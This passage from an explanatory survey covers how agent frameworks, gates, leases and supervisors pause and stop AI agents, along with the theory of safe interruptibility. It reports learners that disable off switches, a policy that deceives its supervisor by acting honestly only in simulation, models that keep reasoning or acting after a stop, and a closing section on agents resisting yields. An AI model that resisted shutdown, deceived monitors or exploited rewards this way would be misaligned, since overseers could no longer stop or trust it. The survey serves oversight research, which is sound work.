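Most developers don't write their own supervisor. They use the pause, cancel and timeout functions of an *agent framework*, a software library for building agents. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these functions in six open-source frameworks against four rules that an operator would reasonably expect to hold:

- B1, approval: no action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision.
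- B2, rejection: an action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
- B3, resumption: each action takes effect at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
- B4, cancellation and timeouts: after the caller learns that the run has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

An action takes effect at its *commit point*, when the tool can no longer withdraw it. An e-mail, for example, reaches this point when the tool hands it over for delivery. A thread that only keeps calculating after a stop doesn't break B4. All four rules are safety properties, so a log can show exactly where a run broke one.

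The tests used no AI model. Khan replaced the tools with short functions that add a line to a log, then checked when and how many times each line appeared. The results therefore depend on the framework, not on a model's behavior.

| Framework | Parallel action lands during an approval pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
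| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before execution | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes, and the timeout error comes only afterwards |
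| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. In the other five frameworks, an action running in parallel with the approval request took effect during the pause. Two of the five are versions of LangGraph, so there are four independent designs. A quicker reviewer wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver a decision.

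Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see which actions take effect during a pause. LangGraph works in rounds, running everything that is ready in each round at the same time. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

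Actions repeat in LangGraph because it restarts the interrupted part of the workflow from the beginning. If that part charges a customer's card and then asks for approval, granting approval charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation warns of this. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of finished work.

Whether cancellation worked depended on details that an operator would never see. In three Python frameworks, Khan found that a tool written to be interruptible stopped cleanly, but an equivalent tool on a worker thread kept running. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even the interruptible tool kept running. OpenAI's framework avoids one of these failures because it rejects a timeout on any tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs.

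Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a heavier platform that records each completed activity so that a program can resume after a crash, and found that it solved only part of the problem. Temporal did not repeat finished work, but a parallel action still took effect while another branch awaited approval. Cancellation stopped an activity only if the activity regularly reported back to Temporal, which is consistent with the platform's documentation.

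This preprint is by a single independent researcher and describes particular releases, which the maintainers may since have changed. Khan got the same results in at least three computing environments and has made the code available to reviewers. Zhu and Wang cite the findings as established but don't report repeating the tests.

Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether each gap is a bug or a deliberate choice. The preprint cites an open issue, filed by a maintainer, about handling several pending approvals at once. It also cites a partial fix and three related bugs that developers closed in January 2026, and collects 13 public reports of similar failures from users. Several reports involve repeated or uncancelled work, but none of these users reported that an action went ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve another.

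### How often models trigger the problem

An action can take effect during an approval pause only if something else runs in parallel with it. To test whether real models create this situation, Khan ran four models in LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks chosen because they tend to prompt parallel tool calls. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. This happened every time a model requested the consequential action alongside another call.

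The set-up makes this figure hard to apply to real deployments. The models' responses combined a consequential action, such as a transfer, with a harmless lookup. The test workflow placed the consequential action on a branch beside the approval pause. In a system that attached the approval to the transfer itself, the transfer would have waited and only the lookup would have run early. The danger is greater when one response contains two consequential actions and approval holds back only one.

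This was uncommon on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 tool-using turns on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. GPT-4o put two or more changes into one response in 9 of the 52 cases where it made any, and Claude never did.

How often a model requests several actions at once depends heavily on the task, however. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not unusual, since the reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks contain at least two changes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often. Relying on any model to request one action at a time is still cooperative yielding,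 so there is no guarantee that it will.

### A gate that holds actions until someone decides

Khan argues that if branches run in parallel and an approval pause suspends only its own branch, a designer has three choices. The framework can make every other action in the step wait, which gives up the parallelism. It can let those actions go ahead during the pause. Or a separate component can check each action just before it takes effect and hold it if a decision is pending.

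SoundGate, Khan's proposed repair, is a component of the last kind. It runs as a separate program, and each tool must ask it for permission before acting. The request names the run, gives a key that identifies the action, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

```
if the run is on the cancelled list:          refuse
if (run, key) is on the released list:        refuse as a duplicate
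if (run, key) is on the rejected list:        refuse
if the action needs approval:                 hold it until someone decides
otherwise:                                    release it
```

Suppose an online shop's agent is handling a complaint. In one response, the model requests a £400 refund, which needs a manager's approval, and an e-mail telling the customer the refund is on its way.

| Time | Without the gate | With the gate, both actions marked as needing approval |
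|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The refund branch asks for approval and pauses. | The refund tool asks for permission, and the gate holds the refund. |
| 10:00:01 | The e-mail branch sends the message. | The e-mail tool asks for permission, and the gate holds the message. |
| 10:06:00 | The manager rejects the refund. | The manager rejects both. |
| Result | The customer has a written promise of money that isn't coming. | The customer receives neither the money nor the message. |

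If the manager approves both instead, the gate releases each once. If the framework then restarts the step and resubmits them, the gate rejects the second requests as duplicates.

The result depends on how the developer has marked the e-mail. If only the refund needs approval, the last rule releases the e-mail at 10:00:01. SoundGate holds individual actions and has no setting that pauses a whole run. A scheduled yield needs one more rule that makes the gate hold every action submitted by a yielded run, including those that wouldn't normally need approval. Cancelling the run would also block these actions, but the run could not resume afterwards.

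The key must stay the same when the framework repeats an action and differ between separate actions. "Refund for order 4411" works well, but a random number generated for each attempt doesn't, because the gate would treat the repeat as a new action. If two different actions share a key, the gate wrongly blocks the second, but at least the failure is visible.

### Conditions, proofs and cost

All of this depends on *complete mediation*, which means that every action passes through the gate. Dobrin and Chmiel place the same requirement on their kernel. In Khan's Python integrations, the code that connects tools to the gate is only 22 lines long, but a developer has to find every tool that can change anything. If the developer misses one, its actions bypass the gate without anyone noticing.

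The operating system can reveal when a developer has forgotten to connect a tool to the gate. Khan used Linux's network controls to block a tool's connections to anything except the gate, so an unconnected tool produces an error the first time it tries to reach the internet. Network controls don't cover files or memory that programs share, which need separate restrictions.

Khan formally verified the gate's decision rules, proving them correct for a mathematical model of the gate with any number of runs and actions. A model-checking program also searched all 74,805,201 states of a small version and found no violations. Khan then ran the same 12 million random operations through the model and the actual program, and the results always matched. This is strong testing, but it doesn't prove the program correct, and it doesn't cover the network or the operating system.

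The work also turned up errors. In an early version, if a tool resubmitted a held action without the approval mark, the gate released the action but kept the old request on its list. A later approval could then release the action a second time.

The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, each lasting 30 to 40 seconds, the median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted, but 20 is too few to rule out occasional wrong refusals. If the gate must also survive a crash, it has to write each decision to disk before responding, which raised the median delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds in Khan's load tests.

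SoundGate fails closed, so the agent can't act while the gate is down. A held action waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a time limit. With Khan's time limit, a separate program rejects the action when time runs out, and a late approval can't reverse the rejection. With Tallam's pause with a timeout, the action goes ahead if no one responds in time.

### Knowing that nothing is left running

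A monitor that has stopped an agent needs evidence that the stop worked. Zhu and Wang tested three ways of blocking an action that the agent had already scheduled. In two cases they only cancelled the task, and the action went ahead both times, even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. In another case they withdrew the permission at its source, which prevented the agent from obtaining new permissions but did not stop the scheduled action. When they also added a *fence*, a check at the place where the action takes effect, it blocked the action in both cases they tried. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded the old permissions.

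The test's actions only wrote harmless records on a local machine, so the test shows how the mechanism works rather than how outside services would behave. A real bank or cloud provider would have to supply the fence, or at least a reliable way to check which requests it has accepted.

Checking each system separately can also miss unfinished work. One system may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore give every transfer an identifier and require the receiving side to account for it.

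The protocol gives one of three answers: nothing can still act under the old permission, something can, or the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is still insufficient when the check times out, the protocol does not conclude that nothing can act. A supervisor could report a yield in the same way. For example, it could report "The agent is suspended, and the status of one payment is unknown", which is much more useful to a monitor than "stopped".

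### Stopping sub-agents

A stop has to reach every sub-agent, including those that other sub-agents have started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has gone, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. The order matters, because a sub-agent might start another while the signal is on its way. A supervisor could proceed as follows:

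1. Refuse all requests to start new sub-agents in this run.
2. Tell the gate to hold every action from the run.
3. Suspend the main agent, then its sub-agents, then theirs.
4. Go through the list of sub-agents again, and report any that are still running or that don't respond.

The list can't grow after the first step. Without that step, a sub-agent could start a replacement for each one the supervisor suspended.

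This requires a complete list of delegated work, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want systems to track it. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can't create a sub-agent itself but has to request one from the harness. The harness rejects any request for permissions that the parent agent doesn't have. Each sub-agent's name begins with its parent's name, so a single search finds all of an agent's descendants.

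*L3M* also makes the parent lend each sub-agent part of its fuel, or computing budget. If a parent with 100 units lends 30 to each of three sub-agents, it has 10 left, so the harness rejects a further loan of 20. When a sub-agent finishes, its loan returns to the parent. The proof about permissions covers the whole tree of agents, but the proof about fuel covers only one batch of loans at a time.

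Limits on the size of the tree also make a stop easier. By default, *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, allows three levels of sub-agents and five running in parallel. If the limit of five applies to each parent, a full tree contains 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. *EffGen* also retries a failed sub-agent up to twice by default. A parent that is still running when the supervisor kills its sub-agent might treat the stop as a failure and restart the sub-agent, which is another reason to stop the tree from the top down.

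Closing the program that started an agent may not stop the agent. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background program manages all sessions, including those of sub-agents, and they keep running when the user disconnects, which is convenient for long jobs. A stop command therefore has to go to the background program. The command also has to deal with waiting messages, because the system keeps them until the recipient becomes active again.

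If the signal can't reach a sub-agent, a limited lifespan stops it eventually. Suppose every agent holds a five-minute lease that its parent renews, and the main agent stops just after renewing its sub-agent's lease. That sub-agent can act for five more minutes and, just before its lease ends, renew the lease of the sub-agent below it for another five. With three levels of sub-agents, the last one stops almost 15 minutes after the main agent.

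Tallam's rule that a delegated permission can't outlast the original prevents this accumulation. If the main agent's permission expires at 10:05, every permission derived from it expires by 10:05, however many levels of delegation there are. But an orphaned sub-agent's permission may still have several minutes left, so a short lifespan can only back up the stop signal, not replace it.

### Resuming without repeating work

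To resume the agent, the supervisor needs both the saved conversation and a record of each action that was under way, including the action's key and whether it succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome. Having both does not guarantee that the model will continue its task sensibly.

Actions with unknown outcomes cause the most trouble. If an agent sends a payment and crashes before recording the result, its record can't show whether the payment went through. Khan found a related fault in LangGraph. After a crash while it was saving its state, the framework repeated a finished action on one machine but not on another. Other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed code changes would correct the order in which LangGraph saves its data.

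A gate that removes duplicates prevents the second payment but can also keep the payment from being made at all. SoundGate records that it has released an action before the tool carries it out. If the tool crashes in between, the gate rejects the next attempt as a duplicate, even though no payment was made. B3 permits this because it requires each action to happen *at most* once. The supervisor therefore has to ask the bank whether it received a payment with that key before resuming. Some payment services also accept such keys and return the original result if the same request arrives twice.

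### Safe stopping points

Some work shouldn't stop at an arbitrary point when the timer expires. A designer can divide it into parts and let the agent yield between them. For example, an agent moving 2 million customer records to a new database can move them in batches of 10,000, each in a *transaction*, which the database either completes in full or undoes. If a batch takes at most 30 seconds, the agent is never more than 30 seconds from a safe stopping point.

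The agent should save the batch number in the same transaction as the records. If it saved the number afterwards, a crash between the two writes would make the agent copy the last batch again.

Other jobs involve several organisations, and no single database can undo them. For these, software engineers often use a *saga*, in which every step has a *compensating action* that reverses its effect as far as possible. If the monitor stops a trip after an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. The airline may keep a fee, so cancelling may not fully undo the booking.

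Payments also often have two stages. A shop first authorises an amount, reserving it on the customer's card, and later captures it, taking the money. If the monitor approves the first stage and rejects the second, SoundGate leaves the reservation in place. Khan says other software should undo it, such as Atomix, which delays actions where it can and compensates for the rest when a task fails.

Compensating actions must pass through the gate too. After someone cancels a run, SoundGate rejects every later request from it, including the request to release the customer's money. The compensating actions therefore need their own run identifier, with permission for those actions only.

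Some actions cannot be undone by a compensating action. If an agent e-mails a customer, for example, it can send a correction, but the customer may have already read the first e-mail. The agent should leave such actions until last and reach a safe stopping point just before them, so that the monitor can still prevent them.

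## Interruptibility: stopping the agent on demand

A yield bound makes the agent hand control to the monitor on a schedule. The main alternative is *interruptibility*, which lets the monitor stop the agent at any time.

Both can use the same supervisor, which then waits for either a stop command or the deadline. Using the earlier figures, if the longest uninterruptible operation takes 120 seconds and the transfer of control takes 5 seconds, the supervisor suspends the agent within 125 seconds of the command's arrival. The command has to go to the supervisor because the model may keep working after being told to stop, as Summer Yue found when she messaged OpenClaw.

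Interruption works only if the monitor notices a problem in time, while a scheduled yield only requires the monitor to respond when the agent hands over control. If the monitor falls asleep, an agent that relies on interruption keeps working, but an agent with a yield bound stops at its next deadline and waits.

Interruption and scheduled yielding work well together. Suppose an agent yields every 30 minutes and its errors begin at random times, on average 15 minutes before the next yield. A monitor who also watches the agent and stops 60% of errors after two minutes cuts the average duration of an error to about seven minutes (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.2), if the reviews at the yields catch the rest. Without the yields, the other 40% would continue until the agent finished. Real monitors' detection rates are hard to know. Anthropic's experienced users interrupted around 9% of turns, but that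 figure doesn't show how many of the other turns needed interrupting.

### Interruptions and learning

An agent that learns from experience may also learn from its interruptions. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside. Its designers give a bigger reward for carrying because it matters more. But it rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Those trips earn nothing, so the robot has more incentive to stay inside and sort, although the designers never changed the task.

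Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make an interruption look like the agent's own choice. The system leaves the agent's observations alone and temporarily replaces its policy. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- **I(h)**, the initiation function, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each history h of actions and observations. It might be 1 when an operator has sent the stop signal, or when sensors show that a robot is about to drive off a cliff.
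- **θₜ** is a number between 0 and 1 that scales I at time t.
- **π_INT**, the interruption policy, determines what the agent does during the interruption, such as standing still or backing away from the cliff.

At each step the agent follows π_INT with probability θₜI(h), and otherwise follows its ordinary policy π. The probability that it takes action a is therefore

θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

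θₜ is easy to misread as the chance that somebody presses the stop button. It is part of the agent, and it is the chance that the button works once somebody has pressed it.

*Safe interruptibility* means, roughly, that interruptions leave no lasting mark on what the agent learns. To make this exact, let the agent learn while interruptions occur, and take its history up to time t. Let V*ₜ be the value of following the best possible policy from then on, and Vₜ the value of following the agent's ordinary policy, both calculated as if nobody will interrupt it again. The ordinary policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of θₜ rising to 1 for which

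V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t grows, with probability 1.

In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to shrink to zero. Either way, the agent should eventually behave as if it will never be interrupted again, no matter how often it has been interrupted before.

### An agent that avoids the place where people interrupt it

An agent can fail this definition by being good at collecting reward. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a two-state example. In state 1, action a earns 1 and takes the agent to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves it in state 1. In state 2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b. The discount is 0.5, so a reward's weight halves with each step of delay.

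Without interruptions, the agent should always choose a, which is worth

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Now let an interruption occur in state 2 with probability θ. The second reward is then 1 only with probability 1 − θ. Even if every later reward were 1, the value from state 1 would be

1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5θ.

When θ is 0.5, this comes to 1.75, and the possibility of further interruptions makes the true value lower. Always choosing b is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore stays in state 1 and takes b forever, never entering state 2, the only state where anyone could interrupt it. By the same formula, avoiding state 2 yields more reward whenever θ exceeds 0.4.

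### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. After the agent takes a, earns r and arrives in state s′, the method moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target. With γ for the discount, Q-learning uses

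Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′].

Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′.

The two-state example shows the difference. Suppose the agent has already learned the uninterrupted values. In state 2, a is worth 2, and b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent takes a in state 1 and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take b.

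- The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the rule uses the best action in state 2, whatever the agent did there.
- The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because the rule uses the forced action.

If interruptions occur on half of the visits, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 from always taking b. Q-learning's targets stay at 2.

Sarsa needs only a small change. Orseau and Armstrong define a variant, Safe Sarsa, whose update draws a′ from the agent's ordinary policy instead of using the action that the interruption forced. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are both safely interruptible if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps trying every action in every state.

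They also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that a sufficiently intelligent learner need not come to resist interruption.

### Can an interruption be certain?

Q-learning ignores interruptions only if it continues to explore. If every visit to state 2 ended in a forced b, the agent would never take a there and never find out what a is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θₜ below 1 while the agent is learning and let it rise slowly. One schedule that they prove sufficient, together with a matching rate of random exploratory actions, is

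θₜ = 1 − c / log t, with c between 0 and 1.

With c = 1, about 7% of stop commands would still have no effect at step one million, and about 5% at step one billion. An alternative schedule depends on how often the agent has visited each state. With the same constant, 99% of stop commands would take effect in a state the agent has visited 10,000 times. Each step is an independent draw, so an operator who holds the button down will usually succeed within a few steps. At a 7% failure rate, three failures in a row happen about 4 times in 10,000. But no number of steps makes success certain, and a yield bound allows no exceptions, so an agent that follows either schedule does not satisfy one.

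The conflict disappears once an agent has finished learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an already optimal policy is safely interruptible for any θ, including 1. A developer can let the agent explore in a test environment, fix its policy, and make every yield certain from then on.

What triggers the yield matters a great deal for an agent that learns while it works. Orseau and Armstrong do not analyse yield bounds, so the reasoning in the next three paragraphs is an inference from their conditions, not one of their theorems.

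Yields can interfere with learning when they are tied to particular states. Suppose an agent must yield whenever it opens the payments system, and the monitor always makes the payment itself. The agent never carries out its own action in that state, so it cannot learn which payments are right. This is the same situation as state 2 with θ = 1. If the monitor sometimes approves the agent's own choice, the agent can learn from those cases.

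Yields that depend only on elapsed time don't necessarily cause this problem. A 30-minute timer will usually go off in a different state each time, and the agent can reach those same states when no yield is due. If the monitor then lets the agent resume without changes, the yield only delays the agent's next action and doesn't replace it.

One exception is a task that always takes the same course, because the agent may then always be in the same state at minute 30. The supervisor can prevent this by choosing each deadline at random between 20 and 30 minutes, which still keeps a 30-minute bound. An agent that can see the clock may also learn to treat the last minute of an interval as a separate state. And it will never learn what happens during a 40-minute operation that it isn't allowed to start.

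Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions to future research, such as one every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, or one the agent is told about in advance. They want the agent both to accept these interruptions and to arrange its work so that they do little harm, which they think may require a completely different solution. Planning around an interruption conflicts with their own definition, under which the agent learns to act as if no interruption were coming. Such an agent might well start a two-hour job at 1:50 a.m. With a yield bound, the harness can do part of the planning by refusing operations that won't finish before the deadline.

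### Several agents learning together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to groups of agents, where one agent can learn from interruptions to another. For example, if two delivery robots share a corridor and people keep stopping the first one halfway along, the second finds the corridor blocked and may learn to avoid it without ever being stopped itself.

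El Mhamdi and colleagues give conditions under which a group is safe from this effect when every agent learns from the group's joint actions. These conditions are not sufficient when each agent learns only from its own actions and treats the others as part of its environment. Such independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected observations out of their learning.

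Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories from a single agent's training data is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if monitors mostly interrupt runs in which a risky shortcut is going wrong, the remaining runs will make the shortcut look safe.

### What decides whether a learner reacts

Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the policy it follows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction doesn't explain why Sarsa reacts to interruptions and Q-learning doesn't, although earlier researchers had suggested that it did.

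One model covers any situation in which the action taken can differ from the one the policy chose. A person may have interrupted the agent, a safety filter may have blocked the action, or a robot's arm may be broken. The model adds one function to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem. This function gives the probability of each actual action, given the current state and the agent's whole policy. Because it can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to intervene.

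They compared four learning methods on two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch on its way to the goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, but many of its movements then become random, making it hard to reach the goal.

| Method | What the method uses to value the next step | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available | No | Yes |
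| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that actually took place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing, since the method compares the total reward of whole policies | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning because the behavior depends on whether the learning objective includes the difference between chosen and actual actions. If the objective leaves this difference out, the agent has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to avoid the whisky. A designer who wants the agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky can sometimes treat the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the interruption as a change to the agent's action.

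A third experiment shows how far a reward-maximising learner can adapt to its supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in each. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the agent would exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and gives the agent a reward of −3.

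Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose reality and try to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor keeps catching them. Based on the stated rewards, they earn an average of −2.6 per episode (0.9 × −3 + 0.1 × 1), whereas consistently honest behaviour would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies find a policy that works honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, which earns 2.7. Each method reached the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring agents may be preferable, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

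### From these learners to language models

These results apply only in part to language-model agents. The weights of deployed language models mostly stay fixed as they work, so an interruption doesn't change how the model behaves in later runs, and a supervisor can interrupt with certainty every time without reducing exploration. An agent may still write about the interruption in a memory file, and a developer may later train a new model on records of interrupted runs.

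The proofs offer little protection for that later training. Developers who use reinforcement learning on language models generally use *policy search*, which adjusts the policy directly according to the rewards of sampled runs. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the policy-search method was the one that learned to deceive the supervisor. Language models trained by other policy-search methods may not do the same, but the theorem about Q-learning doesn't rule it out.

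The proofs also require an agent that tries every action in every state repeatedly. A language-model agent's state includes its entire conversation, and a long conversation rarely recurs word for word. Finally, a language model can reason about interruptions it has only read about, so it might have reasons to resist shutdown that do not come from its own experience of being stopped.

### How current models respond to an interruption

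*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering respond to interruption. The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, three models with published weights, on problems ranging from school mathematics to competition mathematics and programming. The researchers recorded how long each model reasoned about a problem, then interrupted it at set points between 10% and 90% of that length.

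In a *hard interrupt*, the software closes the reasoning section to make the model answer at once. Accuracy was generally lower the earlier this happened. On difficult problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, they kept reasoning in the code comments. Because closing the reasoning section doesn't end the computation, a token budget has to count everything the model generates, and a supervisor that needs the model to stop has to stop the generation itself.

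In a *soft interrupt*, the software tells the model to answer faster. Qwen and GPT-OSS usually did, while Magistral's output changed little. On the hardest problems, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, which Wu and colleagues call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

They also tested corrections, which matter to a monitor who wants to redirect an agent. In one programming problem, the model received an update partway through that a jury's scores started at 1, not 0. The model noticed that this contradicted the original problem and doubted the correction. When corrections came late in the reasoning, accuracy dropped by up to 60%. The researchers removed this effect on the two easier sets of mathematics problems by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, including a statement that it had verified that the update came from the user, but this only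 partly helped on the harder problems. The method also carries a risk, because anyone else who managed to insert text into the model's reasoning could presumably use it too.

Each trial was a single question with one interruption, and the models had no tools. The full test was not possible on proprietary models because their providers don't let outsiders intervene in the middle of the reasoning.

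Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents that act on websites. They built the InterruptBench benchmark from 165 tasks on a shopping site, a forum, a map and similar sites. The user's first request is incomplete, mistaken or too specific, and a later message adds to it, corrects it or withdraws part of it. By default, this message arrives once the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it needed to carry out the first request.

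After a message made one addition to the request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 more actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, completed 23%. Most of the improvement came within the first 10 actions after the message. The interruption seldom ruined a task; in the same scenario, between one and five of each model's 165 tasks succeeded without the message but failed with it.

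In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search box, so it compared the wrong travel times. A monitor who redirects an agent should therefore check the state of the agent's tools as well as its reply.

In a separate test, users sent up to three messages, each with information the task required. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, while Mistral's rose only from 3% to 14%. The third message did not raise DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate any further. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may handle changes better.

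None of these messages told the agent to stop. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. It has 1,072 simulated scenarios, 67 for each of sixteen kinds of unsafe behaviour, including interruption failure. Every scenario was run with 12 models under two prompts, one that trusted the agent to work independently and one that stressed its limits, giving 1,608 episodes on interruption failure. In each episode, a second model plays a user who puts pressure on the agent for up to four turns, and another model then judges whether the agent behaved safely.

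Across all sixteen kinds, the judges found 47.1% of episodes unsafe. Interruption failure had a relatively low rate, whereas misleading information led to unsafe behaviour in 77.9% of episodes and long tasks in 71.5%. Jia and colleagues think the low-rate kinds have clearer boundaries and more explicit triggers. This is plausible, since an order to stop is harder to misunderstand than a file containing a false statement.

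The result is mildly encouraging, but four turns is far shorter than the runs for which people want yield bounds. When 180 scenarios were allowed ten turns, the unsafe share rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The labels are uncertain too. Pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other on 80% of a sample of 160 episodes, and their individual judgments matched the main AI judge's 78.1% of the time. In the supervision scenarios, which include interruption failure, the judges also tended to find more unsafe episodes than a simple check for forbidden tool calls did. A monitor that only looks for forbidden calls could miss an agent that ignores its supervisor in some other way.

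### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and some that control critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to override or reverse its output.

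These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to systems in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An ordinary programming agent will usually fall outside both groups.

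Article 14 sets no maximum time between checks. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could choose scheduled yields as one of its measures but is not required to. The closest thing to a compulsory pause applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A match, rather than elapsed time, triggers this pause, and with some exceptions nobody may act on the match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

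The consensus that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 contains ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Experts from companies, universities and government institutes in 13 countries contributed to it, but it is not law. Principle 8, interruptibility, is broader than Article 14's stop function. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

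The guidance for Principle 8 covers much of what a yield supervisor needs. Developers should put the stop mechanism outside the model's reasoning loop and offer responses short of shutdown, such as slowing, pausing or isolating the agent. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should also undo the agent's effects where necessary, because stopping it may not be enough.

Principle 8 does not set a schedule either. Principle 10, on human oversight, comes closer, since it calls for human decisions at defined points and mentions reviewing actions in batches. But those points depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and the principle does not limit how long an agent may run between them. A company could therefore satisfy both the Act's stop requirement and Principle 8 with a reliable stop button and no scheduled yields, whereas an agent with a 30-minute yield bound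 and no stop button would satisfy neither, because its operator might have to wait half an hour to stop it.

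## Whether the agent has reasons to resist or plan around yields

A supervisor outside the model can suspend an agent even if the agent would rather continue. But an agent that prefers to keep running might try to influence the monitor, hide what it has done, or finish something harmful before the deadline. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on its goals and how far ahead it plans.

### Why an agent might prefer to keep running

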